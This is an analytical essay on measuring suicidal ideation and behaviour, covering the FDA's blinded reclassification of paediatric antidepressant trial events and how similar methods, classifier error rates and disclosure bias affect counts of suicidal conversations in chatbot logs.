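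The FDA chose its main outcome before the analysis because it judged that outcome least likely to be diluted by misclassified events. The broader outcome covered the worst case, in which all the unclear events were really suicidal. Researchers who count only attempts face a similar choice about whether to include preparatory acts. *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, an Australian study, used C-CASA to check the codes that emergency staff had entered, once counting preparatory acts as attempts and once leaving them out.

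### How well the experts agreed

All three raters agreed from the start on 366 of the 427 events, or 85.7%. Two of the three agreed on another 59, and each rater chose a different category for the remaining two.

The 85.7% slightly overstates how reliable the raters were, because many of the events were easy to classify. The panel put 260 of them in the "other" category, and most ordinary accidents can be recognised without expertise in suicide. In the worst case, where all 61 disagreements were about the remaining 167 events, the raters initially agreed on only 63% of those. The true share was probably higher.

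A better measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between events rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The median across the categories was 0.89. In the figures Posner presented to the FDA's advisers in September 2004, the correlation was 0.97 for ideation but 0.81 for suicide attempts, as one would expect if intent was the hardest thing to judge.

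The FDA also checked whether people without special expertise could use the scheme. Two paediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from the agency had two hours of training and then rated 64 of the events, a sample that deliberately overrepresented difficult cases. Their final ratings matched the panel's on 57 events (89%). They rated six of the other seven as more severe than the panel had, though in three of those six the disagreement was only over whether the event was unclear or plainly not suicidal.

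This evidence shows that C-CASA is reliable, meaning that different people who use it get much the same answers, but not that the answers are right. If the rules for inferring intent were mistaken, careful raters would all make the same mistakes. The FDA's auditors said they had not tested whether the answers were right and had no accepted standard to test them against.

### What the review changed

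The panel found 26 possibly suicidal cases that the companies had labelled as something else. Thirteen were suicidal ideation, one was an attempt, one was a preparatory act, and the other 11 were unclear. The panel also removed 12 of the companies' 114 cases. Nine were self-injury without suicidal intent, two were other psychiatric events, and one was an accident. These changes raised the total from 114 to 128.

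The panel, however, counted fewer suicide attempts than the companies had. Counting one event per patient, the companies had recorded 78 attempts and the panel recorded 34. The panel accepted only 33 of the companies' 78 and added one that they had missed. The companies had been fairly good at identifying possibly suicidal events but poor at classifying them. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for whether an event was possibly suicidal and only 0.53 for whether it was an attempt.

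The overall result was similar despite these large changes. Andrew Mosholder, a drug safety reviewer at the FDA, had already pooled the trials using the companies' labels. To exclude trivial events, he kept only those the companies called serious. His overall risk ratio was 1.9, and the panel's labels gave 1.8 for the same trials. The two analyses also differed in other ways, such as how long after treatment an event could still count, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

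The estimates for individual drugs changed much more. Sertraline's risk ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.5, which Mosholder attributed to one additional case in the placebo group. With so few events, how a single one is classified can determine whether a drug looks dangerous.

So was the reclassification worth the delay? I would be tempted to say no if only the overall ratio mattered.

The review made it much harder for critics to dismiss the estimate as a product of misclassified events, such as a patient's slap to their own face recorded as a suicide attempt, or mislabelled mood changes.

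### From 427 events to 89 patients

The 167 events outside the "other" category involved 141 patients. The FDA excluded 21 of these patients because their events fell outside the exposure window, the period during which an event counts as possibly due to the drug. Another 11 had injured themselves without suicidal intent, which left 109 patients. Of these, 78 belonged in the main outcome, 33 for suicidal behaviour and 45 for ideation, and the other 31 had unclear events.

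The FDA then added a publicly funded trial that had just finished, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS). Experts had classified its events the same way, and it contributed nine cases on fluoxetine and two on placebo. The final analysis included 89 patients with the main outcome and 120 with the broader one.

TADS is also one reason published totals differ slightly. The Columbia team counted 25 trials and 4,562 patients, without TADS. The FDA's pooled analysis had 24 trials, because it added TADS and dropped two of the 25. One of the dropped trials had no control group, and the other tested whether patients relapsed after stopping the drug.

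The FDA also had to judge how long after treatment to keep counting events. It chose one day, whereas Mosholder had allowed 30. Laughren thought the longer period was hard to interpret, because stopping an antidepressant can itself cause symptoms and the companies had applied different rules to those weeks. The shorter window avoids these problems, but it would miss any harm that appears later. The FDA later gave similar instructions to the makers of other medicines, and *Suicidality and divalproex sodium*, a company analysis of an epilepsy drug, also stopped counting after one day.

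Decisions like this can greatly affect the result of a single trial. John March of Duke University, who presented the TADS results to the advisers, explained that the FDA had left out patients who moved to another treatment early. The FDA therefore excluded two placebo patients who had suicidal events. Including them would have raised the number of cases in the placebo group from two to four and halved the trial's risk ratio. TADS was the only one of the 24 trials whose own confidence interval excluded 1. Including such patients preserves the balance that random assignment created, while excluding them avoids attributing to the placebo what happened on a different treatment.

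Laughren (2004), in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*, told the advisers that even with better labels, the results still varied between drugs and between trials of the same drug, and that none of the explanations the FDA had tried was satisfactory.

### What the experts never saw

The experts had only the narratives to work from, and Laughren describes the underlying records as often sparse. Before the FDA added TADS, the broader outcome included 109 patients. Of these, 31 (28%) were counted because the experts could not tell what had happened or what the patient had intended, even after three of them had considered each event.

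A more worrying weakness is that the companies did the first search and wrote the narratives themselves. If a teenager told a trial doctor that she wished she were dead, and the doctor wrote down "low mood", the text search would have missed it. So would the wider search, unless she had also been hospitalised or had an accident. Passing thoughts of suicide are especially easy to miss this way, so the count of 45 patients with ideation is probably too low. Laughren thought the only foolproof solution was for blinded experts to read the complete forms of all the patients, more than 4,000 people, but he did not think this was feasible.

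Blinding the panel also could not undo choices the companies had already made. If an employee who knew which treatment the patient received had left a telling detail out of the narrative, deleting the drug's name would not restore that detail. The FDA's auditors did not compare the narratives with the original medical records, so nobody knows whether or how often this happened.

No later review could recover what patients had never mentioned. Trial doctors had often asked only a general question, such as how things had been, and patients on the drug may have had more occasion to talk than those on placebo. In 2010 the FDA recommended that all trials in psychiatric patients use a set of questions whose answers fit the C-CASA categories, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). But *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children*,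 which pooled trials comparing two drugs for the disorder, still had to classify suicidal events from old clinical reports because the C-SSRS had not been available when the trials took place.

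## Counting suicidal events in chat transcripts

The FDA's experts had to infer a child's intentions from the few lines a drug company had written. A chat log keeps the user's own words, sometimes months of them. But a popular chatbot has far too many conversations for people to read, so software has to flag the ones that might be suicidal. Suicidal conversations are rare enough that even good software will produce mostly false positives.

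### OpenAI's 0.15%

The best-known count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have at least one conversation with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

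The 0.15% is the share of people who give explicit signs of a plan or an intention. Someone who writes only that they wish they were dead probably isn't included. The 0.05% is a share of messages and also includes vaguer signs, so a person who sends 40 such messages in a week adds 40 to the message count but at most one to the count of people.

OpenAI did not say in its post how many people 0.15% is. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) gets 1.2 million by applying that percentage to 800 million weekly users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues write that about 1.2 million users a week "indicate a suicide plan or intent", whereas OpenAI wrote only of potential signs. Diel and colleagues describe the 0.15% as covering delusions too, but OpenAI counted possible psychosis or mania separately,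 at 0.07% of weekly users.

We can't turn a weekly figure into a yearly one without knowing how many of the same people are counted again in later weeks. If the same users showed these signs every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 7.8%. The obvious comparison is with a yearly figure. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 5.2% of US adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. So even if the definitions matched, we couldn't tell from these numbers whether suicidal thinking is more or less common among ChatGPT users than among other adults.

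OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially because, with events this rare, a small difference in measurement can have a large effect. In its post, OpenAI gives no error rates for the detection system and does not explain whether the 0.15% allows for mistakes. Researchers still rely on the figure a year later. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who turn to chatbots for support, cites it as the measure of how common such conversations are. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers, but the figures in a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), are about time spent using ChatGPT. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break.

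Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a protocol for suicide and self-harm that describes its detection system but gives no prevalence figure. Counting the system's flags would not provide one, because it also deliberately flags people who want to help someone else, and fiction with suicide as a theme, so that Claude's website can show a crisis line. Anthropic has separately reported that users who come for advice or companionship usually sound more positive as the conversation goes on. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a measure of tone, and a few conversations can still go very badly when the typical one goes well.

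### Why most flags are wrong

The software that does the first search is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into those that may be suicidal and those that are not. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 99.5%. These are assumptions, and optimistic ones for anything as ambiguous as conversation. If 0.15% of a million users are suicidal, the classifier gives these results:

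| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,990 | 6,340 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,510 | 993,660 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 6,340 flagged users are true cases, a positive predictive value of 21%. The classifier wrongly flags just one in 200 non-suicidal users, but they outnumber suicidal users by more than 600 to one, so most flags are false. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

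A positive predictive value of 21% may be good enough for deciding when to show someone a crisis line, since a person who didn't need it loses very little. False alarms do more harm when the response is more drastic. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, point out that they can harm teenagers through needless emergency referrals, lost privacy and conflict at home.

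The classifier is a bad basis for a count because it flags 0.63% of users, more than four times the true rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of non-suicidal users would reproduce OpenAI's figure even if no user was suicidal. Some users surely were, but you can't rule out a large error from the percentage alone.

### What the errors do to a comparison

You might hope that the errors would cancel out when a researcher compares two chatbots. They don't, even if the classifier is equally accurate for both. The share of users it flags is

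observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Se × p is the true cases the classifier finds, and the remainder is false flags. Suppose that model A has a true rate of 0.15% and a specificity of 99.5%, so that the classifier flags 0.634% of its users. The table shows what a researcher would see for various versions of model B, with a sensitivity of 90% throughout.

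| Model B's true rate | Specificity for model B's chats | Model B's users flagged | True ratio, B to A | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 99.5% | 0.769% | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.15% | 99.4% | 0.734% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.30% | 99.6% | 0.669% | 2.00 | 1.05 |

If flagging is equally accurate for both models, a true doubling of suicidal events appears as a 21% rise, because each group's count also includes about 5,000 false flags. If specificity is 0.1 percentage points lower for model B's chats, two equally safe models appear to differ by 16%, and if it is 0.1 points higher, a real doubling almost disappears from the counts.

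A bigger study won't correct this error. With a million users of each model, the false 16% rise would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.12 to 1.20 and would look like solid evidence of harm.

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is also small enough that it could come from classifier errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, and its errors are independent. A non-suicidal user who sends 50 messages then has a 0.50% chance of a false flag, and one who sends 60 has a 0.60% chance. So if people send 20% more messages to model B, its users will appear to be at higher risk.

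Developers also adjust their classifiers. OpenAI has said that it failed to block some harmful content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was changing the thresholds. If a developer lowers a threshold in the same month as it releases a new model, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Accuracy may also differ by age. Li and colleagues note that teenagers express distress through slang, irony, memes and coded phrases that change quickly, and they want researchers to check accuracy separately for different groups. Mistaking teenagers' jokes for suicidal statements could make a chatbot seem to endanger them when it doesn't, while missing their coded phrases could leave a real danger undetected.

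In principle, a researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For model A this gives (0.634% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.895, which is the correct 0.15%. But if the researcher assumes a specificity of 99.4% when it is really 99.5%, the answer falls to 0.04%, and assuming 99.3% makes it negative. To measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check the classifier on about 76,000 non-suicidal users, so it makes more sense to have them check the flags.

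### Adding human raters

The FDA's method of blinded rating carries over fairly well to chat transcripts. Suppose raters confirm 95% of the true cases among the flagged users and wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags. For model A, they would confirm about 1,380 users, 93% of whom are true cases. A true doubling would then appear as a ratio of 1.93, and the 0.1-point difference in specificity would produce a false rise of about 1%, down from 16%.

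The first search can be broad because human raters will remove most of the false flags. A research team could set the classifier's threshold low, add a keyword search, and include any conversation that a user or relative had complained about. It should freeze the search before the study begins and run the same version on every group. The chatbot's offer of a crisis line should not be a search criterion, because raters would then review more conversations from a more cautious model.

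Someone then has to turn each flagged user's chats into a short case narrative. It should quote the user's words with their dates, because a paraphrase can lose the phrase that shows intent. A language model could do this but might leave something out, so a second person should check a random sample of narratives from each group against the original chats. The narratives should omit names and anything irrelevant to the rating, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

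The team should also delete the model version, the study arm, the classifier's score and any banner that the website displayed. It can replace calendar dates with labels such as "day 12", because a date may reveal which version was running. Bentley and colleagues did some of this when they had clinicians rate the safety of a chatbot's replies in 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot they were rating. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently, and the researchers rotated the assignments and checked agreement after every 30 conversations in case standards were drifting. Drift is a bigger threat here than in the FDA's review, because there are 6,340 flagged users, about 15 times as many cases as the 427 events the FDA's experts rated. Rating a random sample of the flags from each group would reduce the work but widen the confidence interval.

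Raters should classify what the user has said or done, rather than predict what the user will do. They can date and check a statement of suicidal ideation, but Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians disagree about whether to assign risk levels at all, because someone labelled "low-risk" may act soon afterwards and someone labelled "high-risk" may no longer be in distress.

As in the FDA's review, each user should count once, under their most severe event. But nearly all suicidal events in chat logs will be ideation, so the team should split that category, from most to least severe, into ideation with a plan or intention, other active ideation, and passive ideation. The team should also keep the number and dates of events, to distinguish someone who mentions a passing thought once from someone who returns to it every night.

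The search missed 150 cases in the example, or about one in every 6,600 unflagged users. Raters can't feasibly read everyone's chats to find them, but they can estimate how many there are by reading the chats of a large random sample of unflagged users. If they found no cases among 1,000 users, there could still be about 3,000 missed cases overall, more than twice as many as the classifier found. If they found none among 10,000, there could still be about 300. The team can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily from users who scored just below the threshold, where most missed cases probably are, and giving each of those users less weight.

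Outsiders can't measure a classifier's sensitivity by watching how the product behaves. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link the accounts, and that most of the tests had probably finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The classifier may have missed the messages, or it may have flagged them without an alert reaching the parent, and only someone with access to the flags can tell which happened.

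### Whose thoughts, and since when

Suppose someone opens an account in March and writes in May that they have felt suicidal since last autumn. The chatbot can't have caused the ideation to begin, but it could have made it worse. Raters therefore need to separate new ideation from ideation that began before the person used the chatbot, and record whether the earlier ideation has worsened. Excluding everyone who was already suicidal would hide any harm to the people most at risk.

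In a randomised trial, researchers can ask every participant about suicidal thoughts before the trial starts. With only chat logs, they can at best look back over a fixed period, for instance by counting ideation as new only if the user's chats from the previous 90 days contain none. Some users counted as new cases will have had suicidal thoughts all along without mentioning them. New users have no earlier chats, so their first statement should be classed as "unclear" unless they say when the thoughts began. The look-back period must also be the same for every group, because a longer period finds earlier ideation in more users, leaving fewer cases that count as new.

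OpenAI faced a similar choice when it designed a feature that carries safety-related context from one ChatGPT conversation to another. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists how much earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should keep considering it. A company can revise its answer as it learns more, but a research team has to choose a period before it sees the results so that it can't pick the one that gives the result it prefers.

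Many flagged conversations aren't about the user. When Anthropic tests how Claude replies to messages about suicide, it separates clear risk from harmless requests, such as questions about prevention research. Another group is for ambiguous messages, including fiction, some research and indirect expressions of distress. It makes sense to treat fiction as ambiguous, because a novelist may need a suicidal character, but a teenager may also give her own thoughts to a character because that is easier than admitting to them.

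Raters should count a story as ideation only if something else the user wrote suggests that it is about them, such as details that match their own life. If the evidence is mixed, the case belongs in the broader outcome with the other unclear events. The same rule applies to questions about "a friend". Most people who ask how to help a friend are asking about a real friend, and counting them as suicidal would be wrong and insulting.

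A request for dangerous information does not by itself establish intent. OpenAI tests its models separately on self-harm intent and on requests for instructions, and a count of suicidal users needs the same separation. Unwanted intrusive thoughts are harder to classify. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) includes, in its instructions for clinician raters, a model answer in which a chatbot tells someone horrified by such thoughts that they are common and treatable. When the thoughts are about suicide, raters need a written rule for whether to count them, because either choice is defensible only if applied consistently.

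These distinctions affect comparisons between models as well as totals. If model B writes better stories, more novelists will use it, and the classifier will flag more of its users who are in no danger. Li and colleagues found that many studies of suicide-risk language lump together ideation, intent and behaviour. A model could reduce the number of users who make plans while more users mention passing thoughts, and a combined category would show an increase.

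### How well raters agree

Most of the recent evidence addresses a related question, whether the chatbot replied well. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the clinicians, because the majority view of three people varies less than one person's rating. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the scoring guide, and had trained on it together, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

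OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These figures are not corrected for chance. If two raters each labeled a random half of the replies desirable, they would agree about 50% of the time, so 74% would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026) is closer to the task, because its raters judged what people at possible risk had written. They sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk. Three raters independently judged a random sample of 20 posts, and their weighted kappas, which also allow for chance, were between 0.94 and 0.96. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. This is encouraging, but 20 posts is a very small sample, and a single rater labelled the other 496. Weighted kappa also gives little weight to small disagreements, yet a one-level disagreement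 changes whether a post is counted if the line between suicidal and not suicidal falls between those levels. A post is also easier to rate than months of chat in which someone's mood rises and falls.

Language models have done worst at rating intermediate levels of suicide risk. Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots matched expert judgement reasonably well at the lowest and highest levels of risk but failed to distinguish the levels in between. In a study of veterans, the models rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. The studies came out between 2021 and 2025, so current models may well do better. Anyone who plans to replace human raters with a model should still test it on ambiguous cases in particular, because testing it on easy cases will make it look more accurate than it is.

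High agreement can also hide a consistent bias. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, asked three chatbots in mid-2024 to score replies to suicidal patients from −3 to +3. The chatbots' scores correlated with those of suicide experts at between 0.81 and 0.96, so they ranked the replies in much the same order. But on average the chatbots rated the replies 0.6 to 0.9 points more favourably than the experts did. A similar shift in ratings of users could add thousands of people to the count, or remove them from it, while the correlation stayed high. A validation study should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the researchers will use, separately for each chatbot's conversations.

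### Should raters see the chatbot's replies?

A classifier applied to whole conversations can wrongly flag a user as suicidal because of what the chatbot wrote. Suppose a user says they are exhausted and can't face tomorrow, meaning an exam. If a cautious chatbot replies with a question about suicide and a helpline number, the classifier may flag the conversation. If a less cautious chatbot just suggests an early night, the classifier has nothing to flag. One extra false flag per thousand non-suicidal users would lower specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%, which is enough to make the cautious chatbot look 16% more dangerous.

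The chatbot's replies can also influence raters. In practice sessions, Bentley and colleagues noticed that clinicians rated less consistently when a chatbot gave longer replies that covered several things. The clinicians were rating the replies themselves, so this doesn't show that they would also have misjudged the user. But a rater who has just read three paragraphs of concern from a chatbot may well become concerned about the user too.

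Deleting the chatbot's replies before the classifier or the raters see the text prevents the replies from influencing the classification. It also hides the model's style, which could reveal the study arm even after the team has deleted the version number.

Without the chatbot's replies, raters can't interpret much of what people write, because it makes sense only as an answer. "Yes, most nights" is suicidal ideation if the chatbot asked about wanting to die, and insomnia if it asked about lying awake. Raters may also fail to notice that a frightening message was a line in a role-play. The missed cases won't be spread evenly across models, because a model that asks direct questions gets more one-word answers. Removing its questions would therefore make its users look safer than they are. Deleting the replies also doesn't undo their effect on what users chose to disclose.

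A sensible compromise is to rate every case twice, first from the user's words alone and then with notes added. The notes would replace each chatbot question with a neutral description, such as "asked about suicidal thoughts", and mark any role-play. If the two ratings give a similar risk ratio, raters' knowledge of the chatbot's replies probably isn't affecting it. If the ratio rises only with the notes, the researchers should check whether raters are using them to understand short answers or treating the chatbot's questions as evidence.

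A researcher can test the classifier more directly by taking messages from users whom raters judged not to be suicidal, attaching replies from model A and then from model B, and running the classifier on both versions. The users' words are identical, so any difference in how many transcripts the classifier flags comes from the replies.

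## Spontaneous disclosure versus asking everyone

Even perfect software and raters can count only what users choose to write. The antidepressant trials had a similar limit, because staff often learned of a suicidal event only when a patient or parent mentioned it. But many of the same trials also asked every patient about suicidal thoughts at scheduled visits, as part of a depression questionnaire. The two methods gave different results, and researchers still disagree about why.

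### The result that didn't fit

The FDA pooled the answers to this question from 17 of the trials in young people. Worsening meant that a patient's score rose above its starting level, and emergence meant that suicidal thoughts appeared in a patient who had reported none at the start. The risk ratio was 0.92 for worsening (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.11) and 0.93 for emergence (0.75 to 1.15). On this measure, patients on the drug did no worse than those on placebo, whereas the adverse-event reports gave a risk ratio of 1.95.

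The conflict is smaller than it appears from those figures, because a worse score on one question is much more common than a suicidal event. If the 17 trials had a proportionate share of the 4,400 patients, the width of the confidence interval implies that very roughly 12% of each group scored worse at some point. If the drug made two extra patients in every hundred suicidal, and all of them also scored worse on the questionnaire, the ratio for worsening would be about 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17, which is slightly above the top of the interval.

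### Why the two methods might disagree

Extra contact with staff may explain the excess. Patients who have side effects from antidepressants call or visit the clinic more often, which gives them more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. If this is the cause, the excess should be concentrated among patients who had other side effects, and it should disappear when staff question everyone on the same schedule. It should also be smaller for events that staff would learn about anyway, such as a suicide attempt that puts someone in hospital.

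Brent, Gibbons and colleagues (2018), in *Antidepressants in paediatric depression*, think that extra contact with staff may have led to more reports of suicidal events in the drug group. They cite a study in which systematic questioning found 2.5 times as many suicidal events as spontaneous reports did, so extra contact could have uncovered many unreported events. But it would have to double the share of events that staff heard about, which is a lot to expect from a few more phone calls. If the 2% of placebo patients with a reported event were only 40% of the true cases, 5% really had one. For the drug group to reach 4% with the same true rate, staff would have to hear about 80% of the events there.

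Brent and colleagues also cite a trial of duloxetine and fluoxetine that assessed everyone systematically and found no difference from placebo in suicidal events. The explanation predicts this result, but a single trial usually has too few events to rule out a doubling of risk. Brent and his coauthor Gibbons have relevant interests. Brent declares royalties from an electronic version of the C-SSRS, the Columbia suicide scale, and Gibbons has been an expert witness for antidepressant makers.

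Treated patients may also have become more willing to talk. Someone too depressed to say much may begin to recover and then mention thoughts they have had for months. If so, the disclosures should cluster among patients who are improving, and many of the thoughts should predate the drug. But more open patients should also answer a questionnaire more frankly, which would raise the scores in the drug group. The scores didn't rise, so this explanation works only if the drug also reduced suicidal thoughts enough to hide the effect, or if patients opened up in conversation but not on paper.

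Or perhaps the extra events were real and the questionnaires missed them. A crisis that lasts one evening may not affect the answer a patient gives at the next visit. Someone who goes into hospital may leave the trial before the next questionnaire. If this is right, many patients with a suicidal event should have ordinary scores at the visits before and after it, and the two methods should agree more closely when staff ask about the worst moment since the last visit.

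Both results could be correct, since a drug could ease mild suicidal thoughts in many patients while provoking a crisis in a few.

Data from the old trials can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, notes that the trials were not designed to look for suicidal events and that how suicidal patients were at the start was poorly recorded. Ascertainment bias may well explain some of the excess, but nobody can say how much.

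### Chatbots that draw people out

An antidepressant can affect disclosure of suicidal thoughts only indirectly, whereas a chatbot can affect it directly because it is what the user is talking to. A gentle follow-up question from a warm model may draw out thoughts the user has had for years. If the model instead gives a helpline number and changes the subject, users may learn not to mention these thoughts again, and the logs will then miss suicidal thoughts that users still have.

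Suppose that 10,000 people use each model. Of those with suicidal ideation, 60% tell the warm model and 20% tell the curt one. Even if the researchers find every disclosure and make no classification errors, they get these results:

| Users with ideation, warm model | Users with ideation, curt model | Disclosures to warm model | Disclosures to curt model | True ratio, warm to curt | Ratio in the logs |
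|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 500 | 240 | 100 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 500 | 150 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The ratio in the logs is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the disclosure rates, which is 3 here. In the first row, the models are equally safe, but the warm one appears to triple suicidal ideation, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 3.8. In the last row, the warm model halves suicidal ideation, but the logs show 50% more of it. If a regulator ranked chatbots by these counts, developers would have a reason to make models that users confide in less.

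The disclosure rates are invented, but some people do tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Adam Raine's parents describe a similar gap between what he told ChatGPT and what he told his therapist.

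*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* gives some of the reasons. It surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support, 71.3% of whom were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant in this last group had a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant went into hospital. The survey included only people who had sought emotional support from AI, so it can't show how common such secrecy is among chatbot users in general.

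### The same questions for everyone

The remedy is to ask every participant the same questions at the same times, whatever they have or haven't said to a chatbot. The questions should come through a separate app or a phone call, because the chatbot's manner could influence the answers. This also lets researchers question people who don't use a chatbot.

Suppose that 80% of the people with suicidal ideation in the first row of the table admit it on a separate questionnaire. Researchers would count 400 in each group and get the correct ratio of 1. They would miss 100 people in each group, but this wouldn't distort the comparison.

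The method assumes that both groups answer the questionnaire equally honestly, but people who have spent weeks talking to a warm chatbot may have become more open with everyone. Researchers can check this against outcomes that depend less on disclosure, such as hospital treatment after a suicide attempt, though these are much rarer.

The best-known tool for asking is the C-SSRS. An interviewer starts with a few screening questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and continues to the full interview only if the person answers yes to any of them. The first interview covers the person's whole life and later ones cover the time since the previous visit, so that researchers can tell old suicidality from new.

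The interviewer sorts the answers directly into 11 categories, so there is no need for outside experts to interpret a company's narrative years later. Five are levels of ideation:

- a wish to be dead
- thoughts of killing oneself, with no method in mind
- thoughts that include a method but no intent to act
- some intent to act, but no plan
- intent and a plan

Another five are behaviours: suicide, a suicide attempt, an attempt that someone or something else interrupts, an attempt the person stops, and preparatory acts. The last category is self-injury without suicidal intent.

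According to the FDA, the screening questions take one or two minutes for someone with nothing to report, and the full interview usually takes less than ten. People can also complete an electronic version by themselves. Over almost 15,000 uses, it took an average of 3.5 minutes when there was nothing to report and seven or eight when there was. This version would be practical for a study of thousands of chatbot users.

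One rule needs changing, though. The interviewer is supposed to add information from every available source, such as relatives and hospital records, before the assessment counts as complete. Chat logs exist only for people who use a chatbot, so adding them would bring back the bias the questionnaire is meant to remove. Researchers should analyse the logs separately.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA revised its 2010 draft guidance in August 2012, replacing "suicidality" with "suicidal ideation and behavior". The revised draft recommended asking patients about both in nearly all trials of psychiatric and epilepsy drugs, and of other neurological drugs that act on the brain. The FDA also wanted these questions in trials of drugs similar to ones that had prompted worrying reports, including some for weight loss and smoking cessation.

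In July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled the guidance a draft, "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are not binding. Drug companies mostly follow it anyway. The companies that responded to the survey in *Prospective Assessment of Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* assessed suicidality in a very high proportion of their trials of brain-acting drugs, and most had used the C-SSRS. They often had trouble standardising the period the questions covered, which makes studies harder to combine. Staff at trial sites generally viewed the questioning positively, according to *Study Site Experiences and Attitudes Toward Prospective Assessments*. Yaseen, an FDA physician giving personal views in the 2024 talk *Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors*, still uses the 2012 categories and calls them adequate for safety outcomes. Yaseen advises companies to record events in as much detail as possible,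 because analysts can always group them later.

The FDA expected better data to show that some signals were false. In July 2023, it began a closer investigation after reports of suicidality in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) asked the makers of three of these drugs to remove a warning about suicidality from their labels. Its announcement doesn't explain how the trials collected data on suicidal events, which matters because trials that rely on patients to speak up are less likely to detect a real difference.

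### Criticism of the categories

Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan (2014) argue that the FDA's categories leave out much of what suicidal people experience. They count 32 possible combinations of passive or active ideation with a method, intent and a plan, and find that the categories cover only six. For example, none of the categories fits someone who has made a detailed plan but does not currently intend to carry it out. The FDA assumed that a plan implies intent.

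Their most striking evidence comes from one woman who recorded 21,210 suicidal events over nine months. About a fifth of the events didn't fit any category, but they accounted for nearly 60% of the time she spent feeling suicidal. In a separate study that compared the C-SSRS with other scales, between 67% and 80% of participants had combinations that the categories don't cover.

Sheehan and colleagues also object to the wording. One category's title requires a method, intent and a plan, but its definition mentions only intent and a plan. Another refers to "imminent" suicidal behaviour but leaves unclear whether that means within a week or a year. They warn that raters will interpret such wording differently.

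They have a financial reason to prefer an alternative to the C-SSRS, since one of them owns the copyright in a rival scale and stock in the company that computerised that rival. An interviewer using the C-SSRS would probably still record someone with a plan but no intent, only at a lower level, so we shouldn't conclude that the scale overlooks most suicidal people. It is therefore more reliable for counting how many people have any suicidal ideation than for measuring severity. In a randomised study, vague definitions should also affect both groups about equally, as long as the interviewers don't know who is in which group.

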